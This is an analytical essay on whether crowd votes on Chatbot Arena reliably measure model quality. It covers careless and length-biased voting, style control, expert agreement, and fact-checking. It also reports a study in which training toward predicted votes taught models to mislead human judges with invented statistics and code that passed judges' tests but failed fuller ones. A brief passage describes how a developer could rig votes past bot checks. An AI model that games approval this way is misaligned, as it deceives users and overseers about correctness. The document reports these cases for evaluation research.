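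The wording of a prompt also mattered. PluriHarms compared prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7 percent of these comparisons the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100, the maximum for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

Less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful, by an average of 13.2 points, so their mistakes may not cancel out. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this pattern has a less worrying explanation, which is that harsh raters may look consistent because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would lead to a better model.

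Some of the inconsistency comes from the rating scale and would not affect the arena. A person who scores a reply at 87 one day and 54 the next may be using the numbers differently, and might still pick that reply over a worse one on both days. Chatbot Arena's founders chose comparisons over scores for a similar reason. A voter who has no view can press "tie". Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

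Their worry is more justified when the two answers are close in quality, or when they differ on something the voter has never thought about. Many votes between leading models are probably like this, since the top models on the text leaderboard are only a few points apart.

### Whether the noise averages out

The usual reply to evidence of careless answers is that a large number of votes cancels them out. For votes that are truly random, this is largely correct. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, and 30 percent of all votes are coin flips. A's share of the total is then:

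0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.57

A still wins, by 57 to 43. Its lead on Arena's scale falls from about 70 points to about 49, and the site needs roughly twice as many votes to establish that lead with the same confidence. A would stay ahead even if 90 percent of the votes were coin flips.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, nevertheless found that random votes can disturb a ranking. They took 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as the true one. Then they replaced a share of the votes with random ones, to imitate visitors who don't care, and tracked three models. With 10 percent random votes, Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

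The two results are compatible. The calculation gives the outcome for a very large number of votes, whereas the study had 55,000 votes over 64 models. That is about 1,700 battles per model on average, few enough for chance to reorder models with similar scores. The rank changes in the study look like chance. Llama-2-13b-chat did not move with 1 percent random votes, fell two places with 5 percent and rose five with 10 percent. More votes would reduce these changes, and Arena has since collected millions more. Random voting is now mainly a problem for new models with few votes and for models with almost equal scores.

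No one knows how many visitors vote carelessly. Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how typical arena users behave, so the 10 percent is an assumption. The site also can't easily find careless votes by looking for people who disagree with everyone else, because careful people can disagree a lot too. The researchers asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", with clear guidelines and no time limit. The students' agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

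The defence fails when careless votes lean the same way. Keep the 60–40 split among careful voters, but suppose now that the 30 percent who vote carelessly always pick B, because it is longer, although it is the worse answer. A's share becomes:

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42

B wins by 58 to 42, and further votes of the same kind only make its lead more certain. The difference between the two kinds of carelessness grows with the number of careless votes:

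| Share of careless votes | If careless voters flip a coin (A–B) | If careless voters always pick B (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| 10 percent | 59–41 | 54–46 |
| 30 percent | 57–43 | 42–58 |
| 50 percent | 55–45 | 30–70 |

The order flips once more than one vote in six is careless. If careful voters favoured A by only 51 to 49, about the margin between the top two text models in November 2026, 2 percent careless votes would be enough to flip it.

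It is extreme to assume that careless voters always pick the longer answer. If they picked it 70 percent of the time and cast 30 percent of the votes, A would still lead 51 to 49. But a defender of arenas needs some evidence about whether voters' mistakes favor one kind of answer, and a large number of votes doesn't provide it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about paid raters who work under stress. If stress pushed each rater's judgement in a random direction, the effects would fade as the data grew. If it pushed most of them the same way, say toward more comforting answers, the effect would remain even if no rater influenced another. They present this as a hypothesis and have not yet shown that it happens.

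A voting bias distorts an arena's ranking when it favours some models over others. A habit of clicking on the left-hand answer, which Arena found in its newer votes, would help every model about equally if each appeared on the left equally often. A taste for long answers consistently helps the models that write them. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, has audited a sample of arena votes and argues that voters reward length and formatting. Arena's style control can remove some of this effect from the ranking if Arena knows which features to adjust for.

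### What a free vote has in its favour

Defenders can also say that the comparison with a purchase is too harsh, because arena voters write their own prompts, a safeguard that a shop lacks. A paid rater who reads a tenant's question about a deposit may have no view on which answer is better, but has to click on something to get paid. The tenant who asked the question has a view, or at least a reason to form one. This makes non-attitudes less likely among people who came with a real problem, though it helps little with visitors who type "Hello" to see what happens.

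A bigger advantage of arena votes is that the models' names are hidden. Someone may pay for an assistant because its brand is famous or because their colleagues use it, and the payment doesn't show the reason. A blind vote has to be based on the answers, unless the voter recognises a model by its style.

A free vote gives most people little reason to lie. A buyer haggling over a house hides how much they want it because the truth would cost them money, but a user comparing two answers usually gains nothing by voting for the one they like less. When people vote for the worse answer, ignorance or inattention is usually a better explanation than dishonesty.

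Developers are the exception, because a higher rank is worth money to them. Zhao and colleagues tested how a developer might cheat. With access to the target model's internal probabilities, a simple program correctly recognised between 91 and 100 percent of the answers from each of three test models, so a developer could identify its own model's answers even when the names were hidden. When 10 percent of the votes in the published data went to the target model regardless of quality, all three models rose by at least four places. In October 2024 the researchers also got past the live site's bot checks, sending 100 automated prompts and voting on the answers. They voted only for ties, to avoid damaging the data. Their study does not show that any developer has cheated in this way, and Arena may have strengthened its checks since.

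These safeguards make it reasonable to believe that most votes are sincere. They are weaker evidence that voters were careful, because a person can sincerely prefer an answer after reading only its headings.

### Payment and return visits

If the problem with votes is that they are free, developers might learn more from what people pay for. A subscriber who spends $20 a month on an assistant gives up other things they could buy, gets the assistant they chose and has to put up with its faults. By the standards of the café example, renewing a subscription is much better evidence of preference than an arena vote.

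A subscription renewal is also a much less precise signal than a vote. It covers hundreds of answers, and the subscriber may have renewed because of the app, the price, an employer's policy or the trouble of moving old conversations elsewhere. It can't show whether the tenant would have been better off with the short answer or the long one. Renewals also leave out everyone who uses the free version, including people who value the assistant highly but can't afford to pay.

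A developer can remove some of these confusions with an experiment. If it randomly gives one version of a model to half of its subscribers and another version to the rest, the brand, the app and the price are the same for both groups, so a difference in renewals must come from the model or from chance. The same experiment can measure how often people come back. Return visits take time, so in one way they are more informative than a click, but people also return to things they would rather use less.

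Hersch's main criticism of Hausman is that Hausman's account gives no reason to trust choices over other evidence about well-being, such as satisfaction surveys and objective measures like life expectancy, when they disagree. A developer could face the same problem if one version of its model won more votes, another brought more renewals, and users of a third reported having fewer problems when surveyed a month later. Users have to pay to renew, which is a reason to take renewals seriously, but not enough reason to let them override the other evidence.

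Some acts take effort or carry risk, and are clearly linked to one answer. If the tenant copies a letter from answer A, fills in the dates and sends it to the landlord, they have spent time on that answer and perhaps risked the deposit on it. Arena's ranking for agents already uses weaker signals of this type, such as whether users download the files a model has made. These signals are harder to collect for ordinary advice, because people mostly use it away from the site.

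An arena could also give the vote consequences. Experimental economists often ask people to make a series of choices and then carry out one of them at random, so that each choice might count. An arena could let the winner of the first vote handle the rest of the conversation alone. A tenant asking about a legal deadline would then have a reason to read both answers more carefully, but if they had never studied tenancy law, they still couldn't tell from the answers whether a deadline was right.

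## Voters who know less than the question requires

A vote can record which answer suits the voter or which answer the voter thinks is better by the standards of the subject. Voters have authority on the first question because nobody else is better placed to know, but they may have none on the second.

Most prompts involve both taste and fact, in different proportions. Someone who asks for a birthday message can judge whether it sounds too formal for their sister, and little else matters. A cook can tell whether a recipe's steps are easy to follow, but a cake with too much baking powder will sink whatever the cook thought of the instructions. A user with a tax question can judge whether the explanation is clear, but usually not whether the tax office will accept the deduction. A proof's validity doesn't depend on taste, although a mathematician may prefer the shorter of two valid proofs.

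Arena's instructions tell visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and the site records one vote without asking what they were judging. A commenter in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a Hacker News thread that jumploops started, quoted the instructions and pointed out that those needs may not include accuracy, since some people want entertainment or want to win an argument. Such votes are good evidence of what suits people but poor evidence of which model knows more tax law.

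### How often voters agree with experts

Chiang and colleagues checked their early votes against more careful judgements. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model on the site at the time, met Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The students used search engines to check facts and spent an average of three to five minutes on each battle.

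| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | User and expert 1 agree | User and expert 2 agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues think the experts disagreed mostly because some prompts have no correct answer. They attribute most of the remaining gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That explanation fits the Llama battles better than the others, because in the others the second expert agreed with the users more often than with the first expert.

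The agreement looks less impressive once GPT-4 Turbo's strength is taken into account. Against Llama-2-13B, users chose it 81.2 percent of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4 percent of the time. If both had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed in about this share of battles:

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.746

That is slightly above the 72.8 percent agreement they reached. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, and the other three user–expert figures are about 5 to 12 points above what chance would produce. Still, much of the agreement may come from everyone usually preferring the much better model, and less from users and experts spotting the same faults in the same answers.

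The result is more encouraging for ranking. The users' votes put the right model first in both pairings, although they understated its lead. On Arena's scale, the users' win rate against Llama-2-13B corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' win rates to about 330 and 370. But this was an easy test, and it doesn't show that voters can order two leading models whose mistakes are rarer and harder to see. The students also counted as experts mainly because they took the time to look things up, so a tax lawyer might have disagreed with the users more often.

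In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which a reader can see without knowing anything about the subject.

Using an AI judge instead of users doesn't obviously solve the problem. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76 to 81 percent of the time, about as often as users did. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans prefer them.

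Arena has also tried to find voters who know more. In November 2025 it launched a ranking called Arena Expert, which includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the scores of 139 models on general and expert prompts, with style control applied to both. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 nearly tied, with scores of 1,465 and 1,460. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440. With a 105-point lead, Opus should beat Grok in about 65 percent of the votes that pick a winner.

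LMArena attributes the wider spread to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the prompts changed along with the voters. Opus may be much better at hard problems in a way that ordinary voters would also have noticed. To separate the two explanations, LMArena would need experts and other users to vote on the same answers, as Chiang and colleagues arranged on a small scale. The expert ranking also doesn't show that the experts were right, because nobody checked their votes against anything else.

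The contrast between experts and ordinary voters can also be overstated. In the Latent Space interview, the founders estimated that 20 to 30 percent of their users' questions were about coding, many of them from developers. A programmer may be able to judge an answer about why a function crashes, but not one about a rash.

### Surge AI's audit

The harshest account of arena voters comes from a post by Surge AI, which reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 percent of them. Surge claims that visitors skim for two seconds, then click on whichever answer looks more impressive.

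Surge gives two examples. In one, a user asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The losing answer correctly placed it at Dorothy's arrival in Oz, while the winning answer placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cake mix meant for one would be far too much or too little for the other.

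Surge sells an alternative to the free votes it audited. One commenter in the thread quoted its advertising, which offers clients "a global community of the smartest people in every field". This commercial interest is a reason to want details of the audit, though it doesn't make the audit wrong. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, how it treated ties, or what counted as disagreement.

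Without those details the 52 percent is hard to interpret. If every vote and every review had to pick A or B, voters would be doing no better than a coin flip, which would disagree with the reviewers half the time. But voters can also press "tie" or "both are bad". If Surge counted a vote for A as a disagreement whenever its reviewer would have called a tie, the 52 percent includes many harmless cases. Careful people also disagree when a prompt has no correct answer, as the graduate students did in the test by Chiang and colleagues, so a disagreement with Surge isn't necessarily a mistake.

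The post includes no measurement to support the claim about two seconds. One commenter described doing the opposite, asking about niche subjects they know very well so that they can easily spot errors. Another replied that this person was probably not typical, but neither had data. Surge's statement that the site has "no quality control" is wrong if taken literally. In July 2025 Arena was discarding about 10 percent of votes for over-repeated prompts, and up to 4 percent more because users had tried to make a model reveal its identity. Those filters catch spam and cheating, but they would have let both of Surge's examples through.

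Surge's examples are good evidence that voters sometimes don't check answers, but weaker evidence that they can't. As a commenter observed, anyone can watch the first half-hour of the film, and anyone can work out that the pans differ. Those voters could have found the right answer with a little effort, so more time or a reason to care might have helped them, whereas a tenant with a legal question might spend an hour on it and still be unsure.

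### How style control works

Voters who can't judge the substance of an answer may go by its appearance. The rankings gave some reason to suspect this by the summer of 2024, when OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini was close to the top, ahead of models that many users considered stronger. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests.

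The research group behind the site described a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It starts by measuring four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each battle it then computes how far the two answers differ. If LA and LB are the lengths of answers A and B, the length feature is:

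z = (LA − LB) / (LA + LB)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens. LMSYS then normalises each feature so that all of them are on a comparable scale.

The next step adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξA − ξB + γz)))

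The fitting procedure now estimates γ, the effect of length, together with every model's score ξ. It can separate the two because the same model writes longer answers than its opponent in some battles and shorter ones in others. If models of all kinds win more often when they write the longer answer, the procedure attributes that advantage to γ rather than to their scores. The new ranking estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

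Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were normalised in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation longer has a 56 percent chance of beating an answer from an equally rated model, an advantage worth about 43 points on Arena's scale. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

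The correction moved several well-known models:

| Model | Rank from votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first on difficult prompts. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension that adds the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

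### Removing a bias or removing a preference

Arena has never claimed that voters are wrong to care about style. LMSYS wrote that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and offered the adjusted ranking to help people see style and substance separately. In the Latent Space interview, one of the founders agreed that people are biased in various ways but added, "It's not clear whether that's good or bad."

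Whether a preference for the longer answer is bad depends on the voter's reason for it. Suppose the tenant votes for a full page because it looks thorough. They will probably change their mind if they learn that the last four paragraphs repeat the first two, because they wanted thoroughness and took length as a sign of it. Correcting for length then removes a bias. But someone who reads on a phone between shifts and votes for the answer with headings because it is easier to follow would have no reason to change their mind, so correcting for headings would remove a preference they were entitled to have. With the birthday message, warmth and length may be most of what the user asked for.

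The longer answer may also be better, because it includes a worked calculation, for example, or warns the tenant about a deadline. Style control then takes away credit the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this problem when it says that length and quality may go together, and Arena gives the same warning about cheerful answers.

The regression can't distinguish these cases, because long answers win in all of them. An experiment could distinguish them. A site could take one answer, pad it without adding information, and show voters one of the two versions at random against the same opponent. If the padded version won more often, the extra votes could not be due to extra substance. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting. Researchers would still have to find out whether voters wanted the padding once they knew it was padding.

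Better-educated voters don't seem to solve the problem. Scale AI, which like Surge sells human-labelled data, describes its own rival ranking in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Verified users of Scale's chat application voted by comparing answers during ordinary conversations. Almost 89 percent of them had a college degree, and more than half had a graduate or professional one. Yet the left-hand answer won only 20 percent of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67 percent when it was 2,000 tokens longer. A degree doesn't guarantee knowledge of the question at hand, though, and some of the longer answers were probably better.

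Scale's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. This looks more like a bias than a taste, since people are unlikely to enjoy waiting. Scale suggests that people unconsciously associate slow responses with deeper thought. But slow models sometimes do reason for longer and give better answers, so even here, correcting for loading time may hide some real differences in quality.

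Style control removes the average effect of the features it counts, so it can't make a vote based on appearance reflect which answer is right about tax law. If two answers have the same length and formatting and a voter picks the one with an invented deadline over the one with the real deadline, the error stays in the models' scores.

### What a large crowd can get right

Defenders can accept that individual voters are often wrong and still trust the total. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now known as the jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The chance that the majority is right is then:

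P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. As the crowd grows, the result approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

| Voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
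| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The majority vote of a thousand people who are each right slightly more than half the time can thus be more reliable than almost any expert. One of the Hacker News commenters applied this to Arena, arguing that as long as users are right more than half the time, "it shouldn't matter if they're experts or not". But the commenter also noted that it is hard to measure how often users are right without assuming what the right answers are.

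The theorem also requires voters to judge independently. If all 1,001 voters judge by the same sign, such as which answer has more headings, they all vote the same way. If that sign points to the better answer 55 percent of the time, the majority is right 55 percent of the time, no more often than a single voter.

Arena's text votes don't fit Condorcet's set-up very well, because no crowd votes on the tenant's question. On the text site, each pair of answers got one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. When Arena introduced its video arenas in August 2025, it called them the first in which several people could vote on the same pair of outputs. The crowd's verdict on which text model gives better answers overall comes from votes on thousands of different questions.

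This makes "right more than half the time" too weak a condition. Imagine that model A gives the better answer to 60 percent of prompts and model B to 40 percent, but B always sounds more confident. When B's answer is better, voters recognise it 80 percent of the time. When A's is better, they recognise it only 40 percent of the time. Overall, they choose the better answer in 56 percent of battles:

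0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56

A's share of the votes, however, is its correct wins plus the occasions when voters choose it by mistake:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32

The worse model wins by 68 to 32, even though the voters did better than chance and no voter influenced any other. As with careless votes, the harm comes from errors that favour one model.

Arena could give more weight to better judges, but it would have to identify them. Its founders told Latent Space that they had thought about ranking users but that this was hard to do on the main site. They found it easier in contests where players try to break a model's safeguards, because a player either succeeds or fails. Statisticians can sometimes estimate people's reliability without an answer key by looking at who agrees with whom, but this generally requires several people to judge the same item.

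### Judging an adviser who knows more

As models improve, more voters will judge answers they could not have written. The programmer Sean Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that this is the main reason arena rankings stop tracking ability. People can easily see when someone less capable is confused or misses a point, but when they can't follow someone more capable, they can't tell whether what they're hearing is profound or nonsense. Goedecke once asked the arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India. He got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives, and he didn't know which was better.

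In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only another doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Yet most people find a decent doctor, largely by using indirect evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), lists what a layperson can use: the arguments on each side, the views of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. An arena voter sees only the arguments. The site hides the models' names, so voters can't take into account any reputation a model has earned.

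Goedecke's argument is too strong for subjects where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A voter who could not have written a program can run it and see whether it works, and a student may be able to follow a proof they would not have found. Voters have also noticed large improvements in difficult fields. The arena's founders told Latent Space that before OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model in 2024, many people thought the leading models were too close for the arena to separate. The new model took a clear lead, with its biggest gains in mathematics and technical questions.

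The best reply is that people judge doctors and mechanics by results. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts, and will stop going to a garage that keeps failing to fix it. Goedecke himself similarly thinks that people prefer flashy answers when they are only comparing answers, but that someone who has to debug a program ends up using the model that gets the job done fastest.

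Results are a good guide only when they come soon and clearly depend on the advice. A driver whose car wouldn't start can find out the same afternoon whether a repair worked, but worn brakes may feel fine for months after a bad repair. Most colds get better whatever the doctor prescribes. A taxpayer who claims a deduction they aren't entitled to may be happy with the advice for years, until an inspector contacts them. The tenant will learn something when the landlord replies, but the ranking will already include the tenant's vote.

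## False claims that voters cannot check

Some people never find out whether the advice they followed was right. Suppose the tenant sends the landlord a letter citing a nonexistent law that requires landlords to return deposits within 14 days. The landlord believes the letter and pays, and the tenant now trusts the assistant on tenancy law. If the landlord had refused, the tenant might have blamed the landlord's stubbornness.

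Economists call a service like this a credence good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term for goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after the buyer has used them. The term added to an older classification, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates with petrol, clothes and wine. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes in the shop, and find out about a wine by drinking it. A car repair is a typical credence good, because the driver can tell that the car starts again but often can't tell whether it needed the new part.

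An assistant's answer can have all these kinds of qualities. Users can see its tone before they vote, and they can learn whether its instructions for resetting a router work by trying them. They may never learn whether a law it cites exists. Arena users vote after reading an answer but before acting on it, so their votes are best informed about the qualities they can judge by reading.

Economists worry about credence goods because the seller usually knows more than the buyer before the sale and, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out, often after it too. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) modelled a market whose customers can't assess the service before or after buying it, and found that it has no equilibrium without fraud. Something similar can happen with language models even if no developer means to cheat. If a false claim wins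 as many votes as a true one, developers who compete for votes gain nothing by correcting it.

### Experts short of time

Checking a claim can be difficult even for someone who knows the subject. A housing lawyer would notice at once if an answer confused deposits with rent arrears. But if the answer cited a court decision she had never heard of, she would have to look it up.

In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking based partly on fact-checking. It found an average of five checkable claims in each answer on its text site. Each vote compares two answers, so a voter would have about ten claims to check. At a minute per claim, that would take ten minutes, and few voters have a reason to spend that long. Graduate students who checked early arena votes with search engines took a third to a half of that time per comparison.

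### Choosing a false answer because it seems true

When voters accept a false claim, there is an argument that their choice doesn't express what they want:

1. The user wants a true answer.
2. The user picks answer B, which is false, because they believe it is true.
3. So the user's choice of B does not express what they want.

This is the same kind of mistake as eating wasabi paste because you think it is avocado cream. But the argument holds only if truth mattered more to the user than anything else B offered. Someone who wants a funny story about Napoleon for a wedding speech may not mind if it never happened. A student may reasonably prefer a clear explanation with a wrong date to an accurate one they can't follow. But the tenant could lose the deposit by relying on an invented deadline.

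Philosophers and economists often handle such mistakes by appealing to informed preference. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, from their true preferences. He defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

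Taken literally, informed preference gives an odd result for advice. A tenant who knew all the relevant law would want neither answer, because they would not need to ask. To avoid this kind of problem, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 1986 asking what a fully informed version of the person would want for their actual, uninformed self. The informed tenant would want the uninformed one to get the real deadline in words they could understand, so informed preference covers clarity as well as accuracy.

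It is also hard to observe. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the American economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to stay closer to what people actually choose. They describe each choice by the options available, X, and the conditions under which the person chooses, d, such as the order of the options. C(X, d) is what the person picks. They rank x above y, written x P* y, only if the person never picks y when x is also available:

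x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

Suppose the tenant picks B when nobody has checked the answers, and picks A once a lawyer has crossed out B's invented deadline. The tenant has picked each answer over the other, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel propose setting aside choices people made while misunderstanding the options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and are hit by traffic from the right. No one thinks the visitors preferred the accident. If an observer sets aside the tenant's choice between the unchecked answers, only the choice of A remains, so A ranks above B.

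Bernheim and Rangel want an observer to have independent evidence of a misunderstanding before discarding a choice, since otherwise they could discard any choice they disliked. For an arena vote, this means showing that the answer contained a false claim, that the voter believed it and that it affected the vote. Fact-checkers can show that the claim was false, but they can't tell from the text whether the voter noticed it.

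### Citations as a sign of truth

Links to sources should make answers easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether voters take advantage of this. Over seven weeks in 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web. Like the developers of style control, they added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which were associated with winning. Answers with more citations tended to win.

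For about 800 conversations, the researchers then used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. In an answer about deposits, for instance, a link to a page on council tax would be irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have rewarded both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

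Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Models that cite more pages, relevant or not, may also write fuller answers, and voters may have preferred the fuller answers. To test whether the links themselves win votes, researchers would have to swap relevant links for irrelevant ones and keep the text the same. The results still suggest that many voters take a citation as a sign of truth without opening it.

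The same researchers also report a result that supports defenders of user votes. They entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ordinary text site, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. The 544 votes were close overall, with 143 for the version with search, 156 for the version without and 245 ties. When users asked for a fact, however, they significantly favoured the version with search, apparently because they noticed some effect of the search on the answers.

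The researchers attribute this to the precise dates, names and statistics in answers based on web pages. Precision is a reasonable sign of truth as long as models take these details from real sources, but a model can also invent them.

### Training a model to be believed

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model to win approval. The models were small even for 2024, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers knew which answers were right.

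In the main test, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained a second model on 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for training the first. Afterwards, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers from before and after this training. They could consult the passage, had three minutes per question and earned double pay for a correct judgement.

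The researchers repeated the test with a reward based on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. They also ran a programming version. The reward was for passing a program's two easiest tests, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge.

| What the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong answers judged right, before training | Wrong answers judged right, after training |
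|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Predicted judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passing two easy program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The judges tried just as hard after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and after the training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests of their own.

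Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote but failed most of the full set of tests.

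Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correct answers. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the reward did not depend on the explanations, which often left the judges of the reading questions unsure. Even so, a developer who chose between the trained models by approval alone would probably have released the misleading one.

This is the most direct evidence against the fifth premise of the case for arenas, that tuning a model toward votes makes it serve users better. The training raised approval while making it worse evidence of correctness. However, the judges marked single answers right or wrong, whereas arena voters choose between two, and a good rival answer might have exposed some of the errors. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, which should help with mathematics and code but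 much less with tenancy law. Models that predict votes also remain in use, and Arena has offered rankings based on them since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

### How Arena checks facts

Arena added fact-checking on 14 July 2026 because, as the company acknowledged, some aspects of quality are difficult for people to judge. The process works as follows:

1. Arena picks a random sample of battles.
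2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "The current president is doing a good job" does not.
3. AI agents search the web for evidence on each claim and give a probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities to fit a set of claims that have already been verified.
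4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

By the launch, Arena had checked over 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from 130,000 text battles and 700,000 from 40,000 battles between models that search the web. The agents judged 87 percent of the text claims and 89 percent of the search claims to be true.

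If an answer makes five claims and each has an independent 87 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. The real share of error-free answers is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers and Arena describes its own checking as very pedantic. The 87 percent figure is also an average across weak and strong models. Still, voters must often have compared pairs in which at least one answer contained a false claim.

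Arena compared models' factuality scores with their scores from votes and found only a weak positive correlation. The models people prefer are slightly more factual on average, but a model's vote score is a poor predictor of its accuracy. This doesn't prove that voters are easily fooled, because most models may be about equally accurate, in which case voters would be right to choose on other grounds. The comparison also uses models' overall scores, so it doesn't show how often the less accurate answer won a battle.

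Ordinary voters may have missed a difference in accuracy between Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 that experts partly noticed. In December 2025, voters rated the two models about equal on general prompts, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts. In July, Arena reported that the Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than an earlier Grok 4, and that Opus 4.5 had been the most factual Opus until version 4.8. Arena didn't compare Grok and Opus directly in that passage, so this is only a hint.

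### What a 25 percent weight does

Arena combines the votes and the fact-checks into one score for each model. For a battle in which both answers make checkable claims, with average probabilities of truth tA and tB, the fact-checking result is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(tA − tB)/T))

If the averages are equal, s is one half. The constant T sets how quickly a gap becomes a clear win, and Arena chose it to make these results vary about as much as votes do. The fitting procedure then looks for the scores, ξ, that minimise a weighted sum of two errors, one in predicting votes and one in predicting fact-checking results:

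L(ξ) = (1 − w) × Lvotes(ξ) + w × Lfacts(ξ)

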